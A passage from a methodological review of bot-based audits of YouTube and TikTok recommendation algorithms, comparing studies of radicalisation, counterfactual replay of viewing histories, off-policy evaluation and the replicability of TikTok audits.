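In the 2022 version, Haroon and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion from the same 100,000 accounts and 15.3 million video views. They reported "increasingly radical" recommendations, with average slant moving from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left and from +0.78 to +0.83 on the right, and growing exposure to like-minded videos on both sides. By 2023 they had revised their analysis and interpretation without a new crawl. They no longer found growing exposure on the left, and they did not consider the change in extremity "meaningful".

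The shared data also show when the audit took place. The earlier version appeared in March 2022, so the accounts ran at least 21 months before publication in December 2023. The audit came long after YouTube switched from rewarding clicks to rewarding watch time in 2012. It also came after January 2019, when the company announced it would recommend less "borderline" content, and after its measures against vaccine misinformation during the pandemic. The results therefore describe a ranker that YouTube had already modified and cannot show how much worse it was before. Since rankers keep changing, the researchers also built a website that publishes each day's recommendations to left, moderate and right accounts.

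### How audit choices change the answer

In 2023 another group reached nearly the opposite conclusion about political bias. Its accounts escaped extreme right-wing recommendations faster than extreme left-wing ones, according to *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023). The two groups differed in how they maintained accounts, how much of each video they watched and how they picked seeds. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested choices like these one at a time in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*. They posted a first version in March 2023, and many recommendations concerned celebrity scandals of 2022, so the crawls probably date from 2022 or early 2023.

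The researchers trained some accounts on 32 obscure videos, many of them about conspiracy theories, and others on 32 popular videos about the same subjects. Each account then opened an obscure or a popular seed video and followed a path of recommendations ten videos deep. Accounts with different set-ups took each step within seconds of each other, so that new uploads would affect them equally. The researchers also compared identical accounts, and counted a choice in the audit's design as having an effect only if it produced larger differences than those between identical accounts.

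The seed video affected recommendations more than the training videos did. Replacing all 32 training videos changed the average view count of recommended videos by 0.84 or 1.82 million, depending on the seed, while replacing the single seed changed it by 1.51 or 2.87 million, depending on the training. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias, meaning that the last video watched can outweigh dozens of earlier ones.

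The 2022 version of the Haroon audit shows a similar pattern. Haroon and colleagues measured how far recommendations to the furthest-right accounts differed from those to centre accounts, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The gap was 0.206 on the homepage, 0.228 on trails that began with a video of the account's own leaning, and 0.060 on trails that began with a centrist video. Auditors who start right-wing accounts on right-wing videos can therefore mistake the influence of the seed video for that of the account's history. The 2023 trail results avoid this error because every group drew its seeds from the same pool.

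The depth of a trail itself affects what YouTube recommends. Across all the trails that Chandio and colleagues collected, recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first level and 6 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. Part of the rise in fringe channels that Haroon and colleagues found may therefore come from following any trail for long enough, which would explain why YouTube recommended such channels to their centre accounts too.

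Several shortcuts made no detectable difference. Signed-in accounts got recommendations similar to those of browsers with cookies, and accounts that watched a tenth of each training video got results similar to those that watched all of it. This supports Haroon and colleagues' use of unregistered browsers and 30-second views, but only weakly, since most comparisons rested on four crawls per set-up. For accounts that watched half of each video and those that watched a quarter, the plausible range for the effect was −3.5 to +1.5 million views, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as that of the training set.

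Auditors also choose where to run their accounts. Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2025), in *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, found that bots in South Africa got significantly more COVID-19 misinformation in their top ten YouTube search results than bots in the United States did. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of colonial content, ran its accounts on machines physically in Kyrgyzstan and used each account only once so that one test could not affect the next. The blank account has also changed as a baseline. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) reports that the homepage now offers no recommendations until a visitor has watched at least one video.

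### Accounts that look for anger

Haroon and colleagues' accounts watched whatever came next, whereas people choose what to watch. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) therefore gave each account a preference. At each of 100 steps, the account received 20 "up next" recommendations, scored their transcripts and picked the best match. Some accounts looked for words associated with anger, and others for grievance, group identity, or negative or positive sentiment. Another group had a deliberately meaningless preference for the letter "h", and a control group chose at random. The design called for 560 accounts, starting from news, fitness, gaming or random videos.

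Accounts that looked for anger got recommendations that scored higher for anger than the control accounts' recommendations did, by 138 percent when they started from news and 271 percent when they started from fitness. For accounts that looked for the letter "h", recommendations scored 20 to 32 percent higher on the measure for that letter, and in three of the four categories the difference could have been due to chance. The ranker therefore seems to pick up common tastes more readily than arbitrary ones.

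To test whether the account's history drove the effect, as they expected, the researchers requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in. The personalised lists scored 6 to 9 percent lower for anger than the signed-out ones, so most of the reinforcement came from the video being watched. An account that opens an angry video gets a list of similar videos, opens the angriest of those, and so on. A stranger who opened the same video would get much the same list. The feedback loop depends more on the links between videos than on anything YouTube has learned about the account.

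History did have an effect, though a smaller one. The researchers periodically requested each account's recommendations for the same set of videos. On news videos, the recommendations for anger-seeking accounts scored 14 percent higher for anger than those for control accounts. On gaming and random videos, the differences of 6 and 7 percent were not statistically significant. Reporting only the 138 percent figure would greatly overstate how much YouTube personalises for anger.

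The gap between anger-seeking and control accounts also widened as the trail went on. Habib and Nithyanand give two possible reasons: the ranker's estimate of the preference may become more certain, or a longer search may turn up better matches. Their design can't separate the two. It also can't show that the ranker responds to anger itself, because angry words cluster around certain creators and subjects. The study, posted in January 2025, is an unfinished draft that gives the number of seeds per category as both 8 and 10.

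### Do scripted accounts overstate the effect?

The main objection to these audits is that people don't use YouTube the way scripts do. Few people watch 100 political videos in a row from one narrow part of the spectrum, and even fewer then follow 20 recommendations without choosing a video themselves. In a 2023 simulation that Chandio and colleagues describe, users who blindly followed the "up next" path saw increasingly niche content, while the ranker reduced exposure to such content for users who chose by their own tastes. Haroon and colleagues cite similar evidence from real viewing, a 2021 study of 915 people's browsing histories in which less than 1 percent of the recommendations that people followed led to extremist channels.

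Defenders reply that a scripted account measures what the system recommends, regardless of what people do with the recommendations. Habib and Nithyanand compare their method to measuring an impulse response, in which an engineer gives a system a controlled jolt and records its reaction, even if the jolt doesn't resemble normal use. Haroon and colleagues similarly say their results show what would happen if users followed the recommendations.

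The reply works for claims about the ranker. The homepage results show that YouTube adjusts its recommendations to a political history, and that finding holds however real people behave. The reply works less well for claims about the public, because the ranker's output depends on the history it receives. An audit that uses a history no real person has may accurately record recommendations that no real person gets. The 36 percent figure describes accounts that followed a particular script, not the share of YouTube viewers who come across a problematic channel.

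Scripted accounts could also understate how much YouTube personalises recommendations for real viewers, because they usually don't like, comment or subscribe, all of which might strengthen personalisation. A fresh browser also lacks a real viewer's record of visits to other websites. Auditors can make the behaviour more lifelike by letting an AI model make the choices, as Morosini and colleagues did on X, but the account still has no tastes that could change.

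Haroon and colleagues therefore make no claim about changed attitudes. Their design also can't show what a person would have watched without the ranker. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that earlier work lacked this comparison, and they approximate it by replaying real users' histories.

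## Replaying real viewing histories on YouTube

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their bots real people's viewing histories instead of invented ones. Each counterfactual bot is a signed-in account that first plays the videos a real person watched, in the same order, and then follows a fixed rule, such as always playing YouTube's first recommendation. Another bot with the same history continues with the videos the person actually watched next. The researchers compared the two paths to try to separate the person's preferences from the recommender's influence. They concluded that recommendations have had a moderating effect, if any, at least since YouTube changed its recommender in 2019.

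### From 87,988 people to 125 histories

Nielsen, a market research company, records the desktop browsing of a panel that represents the US population. The panel covered 87,988 people between October 2021 and December 2022, and 4,583 of them watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers took 24,871 histories from these people's records. Each history was a run of 120 consecutive videos with a random starting point.

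A video's partisanship score is that of its channel. Zero is the average, positive scores are right-wing, and one standard deviation is 0.08. Videos within one standard deviation of zero count as centrist, and those more than two standard deviations above it count as far-right. The scores agreed only moderately with existing lists of left- and right-wing channels (a rank correlation of 0.65). A fifth of the videos had no score, and the main analysis leaves them out.

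The researchers then grouped the histories by the news in their first 60 videos. They ignored the second half of each history so that it couldn't influence which ones they chose. About 66 percent of histories were almost entirely centrist and about 1 percent were mostly far-right. The final sample has 32 centrist histories and 93 far-right ones: 35 with low, 41 with medium and 17 with high far-right viewing.

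Hosseinmardi and colleagues call these 125 histories "focal users", but they come from fewer than 125 people. The whole far-right group, from which the 93 came, contained 144 histories from only 90 viewers. The findings that attracted the most attention, about the most partisan viewers, are therefore based on a small number of people.

### Four bots with the same past

For each history, four bots separately watched the first 60 videos. They then took different paths for another 60:

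- The control bot played the next 60 videos in the person's real history.
- The "up next" bot always played the first video in the sidebar, the list beside the current video.
- The random-sidebar bot picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- The random-homepage bot picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and halved the pauses between videos. This compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers used more than 150 Google accounts and cleared each account's watch history before reusing it. They chose signed-in accounts because, in their own tests, the relationship between watch history and recommendations was different in signed-out browsers. Chandio and colleagues had detected no such difference.

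The plan was to run the experiment three times for each history, but it ran 2.61 times on average and produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each.

### What the subtraction measures

The researchers define a user's preference as

preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

If the control bot's videos average 0.15 and the "up next" bot's average 0.05, the preference is 0.10. A positive number means the real person watched more right-wing content than the "up next" bot did by following recommendations.

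For centrist histories, all four bots ended up near zero. For far-right histories, all three rule-following bots moved towards the centre while the control bot stayed to the right, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers. Results were similar in a separate experiment with far-left histories, and in one where the bots copying the 17 most far-right histories also subscribed to the three channels each person had visited most.

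To see what the gap depends on, the researchers fitted a regression:

preference at step t = α + β₁t + β₂C + β₃R + β₄F

Here t is the number of videos since the bots separated, and C, R and F are the numbers of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60. The researchers estimated the following coefficients.

| Term | Up next | Random sidebar | Random homepage |
|---|---|---|---|
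| Constant (α) | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Each further step (β₁) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Each centrist video (β₂) | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Each right-wing video (β₃) | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Each far-right video (β₄) | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Share of variation explained | 5.5% | 3.4% | 6.6% |

Ten extra far-right videos in the first half of a history add 0.03 to the predicted gap for the "up next" bot, or more than a third of a standard deviation. The researchers also treat the positive constants as confirmation that the recommender has a moderating effect. But in their formula, the constant is the predicted gap at step zero for somebody who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos. Hardly anyone fits that description, so the direct comparison between groups of viewers is better evidence.

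The coefficient for each further step is the most direct test of an exposure loop, because a loop should change the recommendations from one step to the next. All three estimates round to zero, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that none differs significantly from it, though they had marked the "up next" estimate as significant in an earlier version. Rounding could also hide a gradual change, since a coefficient just under 0.0005 would appear in the table as 0.000 but add up to almost 0.03 over 60 steps, as large as the constant for that bot. The results are therefore evidence against a rapid slide towards extremes, but they don't rule out a slow one.

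These results are consistent with Haroon and colleagues' finding that YouTube recommends videos to partisan accounts that match their politics, because a list can lean right and still lean less far right than the viewer does. For somebody who watches mostly far-right channels, almost any mixture will be more moderate. A cooking video would probably score near zero and lower the average, so "moderating" may partly mean that the recommender mixes entertainment in with politics.

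The researchers also looked at bursts, in which several of the last six videos a person watched before the bots separated were far-right. Earlier work had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing afterwards. If the recommender overreacted to bursts, the rule-following bots should have moved right as well. Instead, the gap between them and the control bot generally grew with the number of far-right videos in the burst. The researchers infer that a burst marks a change in the person's own preferences. This rules out an overreaction after the burst, but a recommendation may have started the burst itself.

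### How quickly the recommendations change back

The second experiment measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to an account that has stopped watching them. The researchers define this "forgetting time" as the number of videos the account watches after it stops before its recommendations look like those of a moderate viewer who never watched far-right videos.

The researchers used 44 of the far-right histories. Some bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and others for 120. Each bot then followed the history of a randomly chosen centrist viewer for another 120 videos, while the researchers recorded the sidebar and homepage at every step. This produced 233 trajectories.

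After a 30-video far-right history, the sidebar took about 30 centrist videos to become indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from it between the 30th and 40th step. The homepage started out less partisan, and its average partisanship also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but it still included a small share of far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history did not affect how fast the sidebar changed, but it slowed the decline on the homepage, where average partisanship was still higher at the end.

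The bots in this experiment followed a script regardless of what YouTube recommended, so the recommendations could not influence what they watched. This left only the other half of the exposure loop, the effect of past viewing on recommendations, which faded as the bots watched new videos.

A simple model shows why that differs from what a person would experience. Suppose each new video replaces a tenth of the account's stored profile, and the feed's far-right share always matches the profile's. After n centrist videos, the far-right part of the profile has shrunk to 0.9ⁿ of its original size, or 4 percent after 30 videos. Now suppose a person takes half of their videos from the feed, in the proportions it offers, and the other half are centrist. Each step then preserves 95 percent of the far-right part instead of 90 percent, so 21 percent is left after 30 videos, and it takes about 60 to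 get below 5 percent. Someone who took every video from the feed would never lose the far-right part. The forgetting time from the experiment is therefore best read as a minimum for people who still accept some recommendations.

The sidebar is also a poor place to measure how long an account's history affects recommendations. In Reissman and Gardiner's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania, Hosseinmardi explains that the sidebar relates more to the video now playing, while the homepage relates more to the person's preferences. If so, the sidebar changed quickly partly because it depended little on the account's history. The homepage is the better measure, and it still showed traces of a far-right history after 90 centrist videos.

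### Earlier recommendations in the viewing history

The researchers attribute the gap between the bots to preferences that the user brought to YouTube, which they call "exogenous". But a person in the Nielsen panel may have used YouTube for years before the 120 recorded videos, and its recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the control bot copied.

Two viewers could have identical records of 120 videos, averaging 0.15, even though YouTube influenced only one of them. The first already had these tastes before using YouTube. The second would have averaged 0.05 without it, but a year of recommendations raised that to 0.15. An "up next" bot that watches the same first 60 videos then averages 0.10. The subtraction gives both viewers a preference of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 and implies that the recommender moderates them. For the second viewer, this conclusion misses the earlier shift of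 0.10 that the recommender caused. Running more bots wouldn't distinguish the two viewers, because both supply the same input.

People who build recommenders have known about the general problem for years. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) calls it "algorithmic confounding" when a platform models behaviour without accounting for the recommendations that helped produce it. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a simulated recommender makes this mistake and infers that two users with different tastes have the same ones. An auditor who infers preferences from a viewing history could make the same mistake.

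Morosini and colleagues make this point about audits in general, arguing that any measure of a person's ideology based on their engagement history reflects both the person and the algorithm. They don't direct this at the counterfactual bots, but it applies to how Hosseinmardi and colleagues sorted their viewers into centrist and far-right groups. Morosini and colleagues avoid the problem by writing each account's political views in advance, though this means the people they study are invented.

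*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how past preferences affect both what a person is offered and what they choose, and how what they watch then affects later recommendations and tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge a "complex feedback loop" of this kind in their introduction but don't list past influence among the limits of their method.

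Direct evidence shows that recommendations affect viewing histories. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, gave a browser extension to 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month. In one group, the extension played videos from balanced news channels in the background for two weeks, unseen by the user. YouTube began recommending more news to these users, and they watched more of it themselves. Recommendations had a stronger effect on viewing than viewing had on later recommendations. If a bot replayed one of these histories, the subtraction would count the extra news as the user's own preference.

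In the same experiment, Yu and colleagues found no effect on the political attitudes they surveyed, which suggests a limit to the problem. Liu and colleagues similarly changed what people watched without a detectable short-term change in their attitudes. A viewing history can therefore reflect past influence on what a person watched even when their political views have stayed the same.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues could also point to earlier studies that followed real viewers for many months. On average, these viewers' consumption of radical videos didn't grow over time or during a session, and it correlated strongly with what they read and watched elsewhere on the web. If YouTube had created these tastes, we would expect them to grow on YouTube. The findings make a large average effect less likely, but an average can hide a few people who changed a great deal, and the studies would miss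 any shift that happened before they began recording.

### What the experiment holds fixed

Many of the videos the control bot replayed probably reached the real person through the recommender, since YouTube says recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search. The experiment therefore compares a person choosing videos with the recommender's help to a bot following recommendations blindly. It measures what changes when the person stops choosing, which is narrower than the recommender's total effect.

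Suppose a sidebar offers 30 videos, of which 24 score 0 and six score 0.20. A bot that picks at random will average 0.04, and a person who always picks one of the six will average 0.20. The difference of 0.16 is a joint effect of the person's preference and the recommender, because the person could not have picked those videos if the sidebar had left them out. Subtracting the bot's average from the person's cannot represent a joint effect, so it attributes the whole difference to the person's preference.

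The replayed choices are also fixed in advance. If YouTube offers the control bot an unusually attractive centrist video, the bot ignores it and plays the next entry in the history, though a real person might have clicked. The design can therefore show what a feed contains when an account behaves in a certain way, but not how somebody would have responded to a different feed.

Sixty videos of history and 60 of observation cover only a short period of a person's viewing, so an effect that grows by a tiny amount per video would be hard to detect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that they can't rule out a different result if the bots had watched at normal speed over many months.

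The experiment also doesn't measure the slower feedback loop created by retraining. YouTube says its system learns every day from more than 80 billion signals, so a few hundred bots would have a negligible effect on it. If retraining on other people's clicks had already made partisan videos more common in everyone's recommendations, that increase would have been part of the experiment's baseline.

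The researchers acknowledge several other limits. They ran the bots in early 2023 on histories recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. They know of no major change to the recommender in between, but the news had changed. The US midterm elections, for instance, took place in November 2022, within the recorded period. Where a history covers the campaign, part of the gap may reflect a quieter period for political videos by the time the bots ran. The panel also excludes viewing on phones, and scoring each channel as a whole misses differences between its videos.

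They also restrict their conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube began demoting "borderline" content, such as conspiracy theories that don't quite break its rules. The company credits this change with a 70 percent drop in the time US viewers spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. As far as the researchers know, the earlier version of the recommender can't be recreated for testing.

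### Why this isn't a true replay

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to replay old viewing histories on YouTube in early 2023. The bots reproduced only what the viewers had watched, and their recommendations came from a newer recommender and the videos available at that time. A true replay would rerun YouTube itself from a past date with only one input changed, which black-box access doesn't allow.

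Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated each run because, they note, two identical profiles with identical viewing would still get different recommendations. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found the same randomness on TikTok. They recorded the data that the app sent about one account's viewing and sent equivalent data on behalf of four new accounts. All five then received statistically indistinguishable shares of cooking videos, well above those of blank accounts, but the researchers caution that copying a history doesn't produce an identical feed.

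As with the accounts on X that differed only in stated age, what an outsider can estimate is a difference between averages:

effect = E[Y | history h, rule 1] − E[Y | history h, rule 2]

Here Y could be the partisanship of the videos, averaged over many runs with the same history h. With 2.61 runs per history, the estimate for any one viewer is rough, so the findings depend on pooling many viewers. Nobody can use the estimate to determine which video a particular person would have seen next under another rule.

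### How platforms replay their own logs

Engineers at a platform can run a different kind of replay, using data collected with one recommender to estimate how well another would have performed (*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2026). Li, Chu and colleagues introduced a simple version at Yahoo in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010).

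The method starts with a log of visits in which the site chose the displayed article at random. Engineers then run a new ranker on each logged visit to see which article it would have picked. They keep only the visits where its pick matches the article the visitor saw. With four equally likely articles and 100,000 visits, about 25,000 will match. If 1,500 of those visitors clicked, the new ranker's estimated click rate is 6 percent. Because the site chose the displayed articles at random, the estimate is unbiased under the method's assumptions.

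When some items had a better chance of appearing than others, engineers can correct for that by weighting:

estimated value = (1/n) × sum over all n displays of (reward × new ranker's probability of the item ÷ logged probability of the item)

Suppose a service chooses at random between two images for a film, showing A with a probability of 80 percent and B with a probability of 20 percent. Over 1,000 displays, A appears 800 times and leads to 80 plays, while B appears 200 times and leads to 40. A new ranker that always shows B gets an estimated value of 40 × (1 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.20, or one play for every five displays. The original mixture achieved 0.12. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) uses this calculation. Netflix sets aside a small fraction of its traffic for random choices and records the exact probability of each one.

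In their replays, Hosseinmardi and colleagues changed the viewer's behaviour but had to use whichever recommender was running. Netflix can do the opposite, changing the recommender and keeping the recorded reactions of real people. This comes closer to showing what a person would have done with a different feed, but it requires a log of what the service displayed and with what probability. Outsiders rarely have anything similar, though Kuaishou's published data on random videos are an exception. A Nielsen panel records the pages people visited but not the recommendations they passed over.

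Platforms can't always meet these conditions either. According to *Beyond IPS* (2026), in advertising systems with several stages, later operations such as caching and audience targeting mean that the probability of an action isn't recorded and is hard to define. Engineers then have to predict how people would respond to items that rarely or never appear in the log, and those predictions can be systematically wrong.

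Replay is also less reliable when conditions change. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) rejects the idea that replay is nearly unbiased for live recommendation. A news story may last from a few hours to two days, and it gets fewer clicks as it ages. In the example with four articles, a learning ranker gets data from only a quarter of the visits, so it has a quarter of the usual data on each story before the story expires.

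For preference shifts, a bigger obstacle is the length of the sequence. Matching one display out of four is easy, but if a platform picked each of 60 videos at random from ten candidates, the chance of reproducing a particular sequence would be 1 in 10⁶⁰. Weighting doesn't solve this, because the weights multiply at every step and a few histories soon dominate the estimate. Offline replay therefore works well for the next click but badly for tastes that develop over months. The people in a platform's logs, like those in the Nielsen panel, also arrived with tastes that earlier recommendations may have shaped.

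## Bot audits of TikTok and whether they can be repeated

On YouTube, an auditor must choose which recommendation a bot follows, and the results depend heavily on that choice. TikTok's main feed, "For You", plays one video at a time, so a bot can only react to the current video and swipe to the next. Researchers can therefore record everything the ranker showed an account, in order, along with the account's reactions. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used such records to measure how quickly the feed fills with a topic that an account likes.

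### Bots that like gaming or food

The researchers ran 42 bots on TikTok's website between June and August 2024, using US internet addresses. Fourteen bots simulated an interest in gaming, 14 in food and 14 in both. Most of them watched about 500 videos a day for roughly a week.

The bot used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify each video as on or off the bot's topic, based on the video's description and hashtags. If the video was on topic, the bot liked it, watched it again one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the bot watched 5 to 10 percent of the video and moved on.

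Baumann and colleagues measured amplification by tracking the share of on-topic videos in a window that moved along the feed. They used change-point detection, a standard statistical method, to find where this share began to rise. In most runs, it began to rise within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing.

| Average per group | Gaming | Food | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos watched before the rise began | 66 | 140 | 93 |
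| Speed of the rise (percentage points per video) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| On-topic share of all videos | 67.4% | 52.3% | 67.2% |

At 0.9 points per video, a feed with 10 percent gaming would reach 55 percent after another 50 videos.

The researchers also wanted control accounts with no interests, but TikTok removed those bots during the experiment, so they used two substitutes. The first was the share of on-topic videos in each bot's own feed before that share rose. This exaggerates the contrast a little, because the method sets the boundary between before and after where the share jumps. The second was the topic's share in the feeds of bots with a different interest. The food bots' feeds contained about 3 percent gaming on average, and the gaming bots' feeds contained under 2 percent food.

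That second baseline is probably too low, since a feed full of gaming has little room for food. Gaming took up a larger share of the feed, but using this baseline puts food ahead when the increase is measured as a multiple of baseline (about 36 times, against 24 for gaming, in the run-by-run data). The main finding still holds, because gaming never made up more than about 10 percent of any food bot's feed.

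### Learning an interest or reinforcing it

This is close to a direct measurement of an exposure loop. The bots reacted by the same rule throughout, so changing preferences can't explain the changes in their feeds. The record also contains both halves of the loop. More gaming videos led to more likes and rewatches, and the feed then contained more gaming videos.

A rising share could still mean only that the ranker was learning about a fixed interest, after which the feed would settle. The feeds did level off, on average. Baumann and colleagues estimated how likely the next video was to be on topic, given the current one. For gaming bots, the chance was 68.4 percent after a gaming video and 67 percent after anything else. The long-run share s therefore satisfies

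s = 0.684s + 0.67(1 − s)

which gives 68 percent. About a third of the feed stayed off topic, whereas in the earlier 60/40 example the favoured topic went on to take almost everything.

The bots with two interests offer better evidence of reinforcement. Their rule treated gaming and food alike, yet one bot's final feed was 91 percent gaming and 2 percent food, while another's was 81 percent food and less than 1 percent gaming. Gaming led in 11 of the 14 runs and food in three. If the ranker had learned that these accounts liked both topics equally, their feeds should have been more alike. Small early differences seem to have grown, although TikTok may also have placed the accounts in different internal test groups.

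Kaplan and colleagues tested on the mobile app whether a user can reverse the process. They made 15 runs, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In every run, an account watched 25 search results on its topic and then browsed 200 videos in the feed, watching only the on-topic ones. The researchers copied that account's feed history to new accounts, which rejected the topic over the next 200 videos. Some skipped the on-topic videos, while others watched them and then pressed "Not interested".

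Both methods reduced the topic's share of the feed. The button usually worked better, but users have to find it in the share menu or by holding a finger on the video. For the last 200 videos, half of these accounts resumed watching the topic while the others kept rejecting it. The topic soon dominated the feeds of many accounts that resumed watching it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. Since the accounts shared a history and had rejected the topic in the same way, the comparison isolates the effect of watching it again.

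Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, found the opposite trend. Their bots trained their accounts by watching up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, then watched up to 1,200 videos from the feed. Political content jumped after the training and then declined, though it stayed well above the level in neutral accounts' feeds. Baumann and colleagues' bots kept engaging with their topic for a week, which may be why its share stayed high.

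### Why gaming might rise faster than food

Baumann and colleagues list possible reasons for the difference between topics. Other users may engage more with gaming videos, so the ranker promotes them more strongly. TikTok may have more gaming videos. The ranker may recognise gaming more easily because it is a narrower category, or it may treat the two topics differently in some other way.

The bots can't separate these causes because they record only the final order. A video can score 0.20 because users have a 20 percent chance of liking it and a like has a weight of 1, or because the chance is 10 percent and the weight is 2. A larger supply of gaming videos with ordinary scores could also fill the feed. An auditor would need the list of candidate videos, the predictions and the weights to tell which explanation is right.

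The audit itself may also have contributed. GPT-3.5 read only the text attached to each video. If it missed food videos more often than gaming videos, the food bots would have skipped some videos they were supposed to like, giving the ranker weaker evidence of their interest.

Ibrahim and colleagues had the same problem when they audited TikTok for political skew. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The researchers built 48 models in which recommendations depended only on publicly visible numbers such as likes, plays and follower counts. The models predicted a much smaller skew than the researchers observed, so these numbers are unlikely to explain it. The researchers still couldn't tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else was responsible.

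### Repeating the earlier audits

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to repeat two earlier studies. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) used bots to compare the effects of location, watch time, likes and follows. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) combined viewing histories from real users with data from a few bots.

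The new audit ran in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's. In most of its 17 set-ups, one account performed the action being tested, such as liking videos with certain hashtags, while a control account ran at the same time without performing it. Each account was meant to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 audit |
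|---|---|---|
| Does location affect the feed? | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| How much of the feed matches the user's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |
| Which action has the most effect? | Following a creator | Watching for longer |
| Does watching beyond 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, at four times its full length |
| How similar are the feeds of two identical accounts? | 35% | 10% |

The last row uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of hashtags two videos share divided by the number of different hashtags across both. If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two, they score 20 percent.

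Mosnar and colleagues can't say how much of the difference comes from changes at TikTok, because they had to alter the experiment in many ways to run it. The code that Boeker and Urman published lacked essential parts, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code didn't work. One of the original bots had followed a sporting event that had long since ended. Some earlier bots had watched videos of interest for less time than irrelevant ones, which may have weakened the apparent effect of watch time.

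TikTok also made the audit harder. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, and the structure of the web page changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. It banned bots in Italy so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. The whole effort took about nine person-months.

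The most serious problem is that TikTok's ranker may never have received the likes and follows whose effects the audit was trying to measure. After the experiment, the researchers used European data protection law to request their bots' records from TikTok. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The audit's finding that watching matters more than following is therefore much weaker than it looks.

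This also affects other website audits, such as the one by Baumann and colleagues, whose bots liked videos and followed creators through a browser. If TikTok was already discarding those actions in summer 2024, the amplification measured in that audit came mainly from rewatching. That would fit the strong effect Mosnar and colleagues found when bots watched a video for four times its length.

Some conclusions also depended on how the researchers compared feeds. By the Jaccard index, feeds from accounts in different countries were mostly far less similar than feeds from accounts within the United States. Most of that gap disappeared when a single matching hashtag was enough to count two videos as similar. US accounts then scored 80 to 90 percent with one another, and accounts elsewhere still scored around 65 percent. An auditor who reported only one measure could therefore describe location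 as decisive or fairly minor, depending on the measure.

### What donated histories add

Vombatkere and colleagues avoided artificial behaviour by using data that 347 people had requested from TikTok and donated. The data covered 9.2 million views. For the main analysis, they used the first 1,000 videos in the histories of each of the 220 people with long enough records.

The researchers counted a video as personalised if it met at least one of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked, or coming from the same creator as one the user had recently watched to the end. Slightly more than half of the real users' videos met at least one condition. For comparison, so did 31 percent of the videos shown to five bots that mostly acted at random, and 20 percent of the real users' videos after the researchers shuffled them among different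 people. Subtracting that 20 percent gives the lower end of their estimate that TikTok personalises 30 to 50 percent of videos.

The personalised share stayed roughly constant after about the first 100 videos, so there is no sign that the average person's feed kept narrowing over the rest of the 1,000. But matching hashtags wouldn't reveal a move from mild to extreme videos on the same topic, and real people may have changed how they reacted along the way.

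The researchers concluded that likes and follows drive personalisation most. The 40 users with the most personalised feeds liked 14 percent of their videos, against 3 percent for the 40 with the least personalised feeds. Videos from creators they followed made up 30 percent of the first group's feeds and 2 percent of the second's. However, the seven conditions for counting a video as personalised include likes and follows, so somebody who likes many videos will tend to have more videos counted as personalised even if the ranker ignores likes. The relative importance of likes and watch time remains unsettled, both for this reason and because of the missing actions in the 2025 audit.

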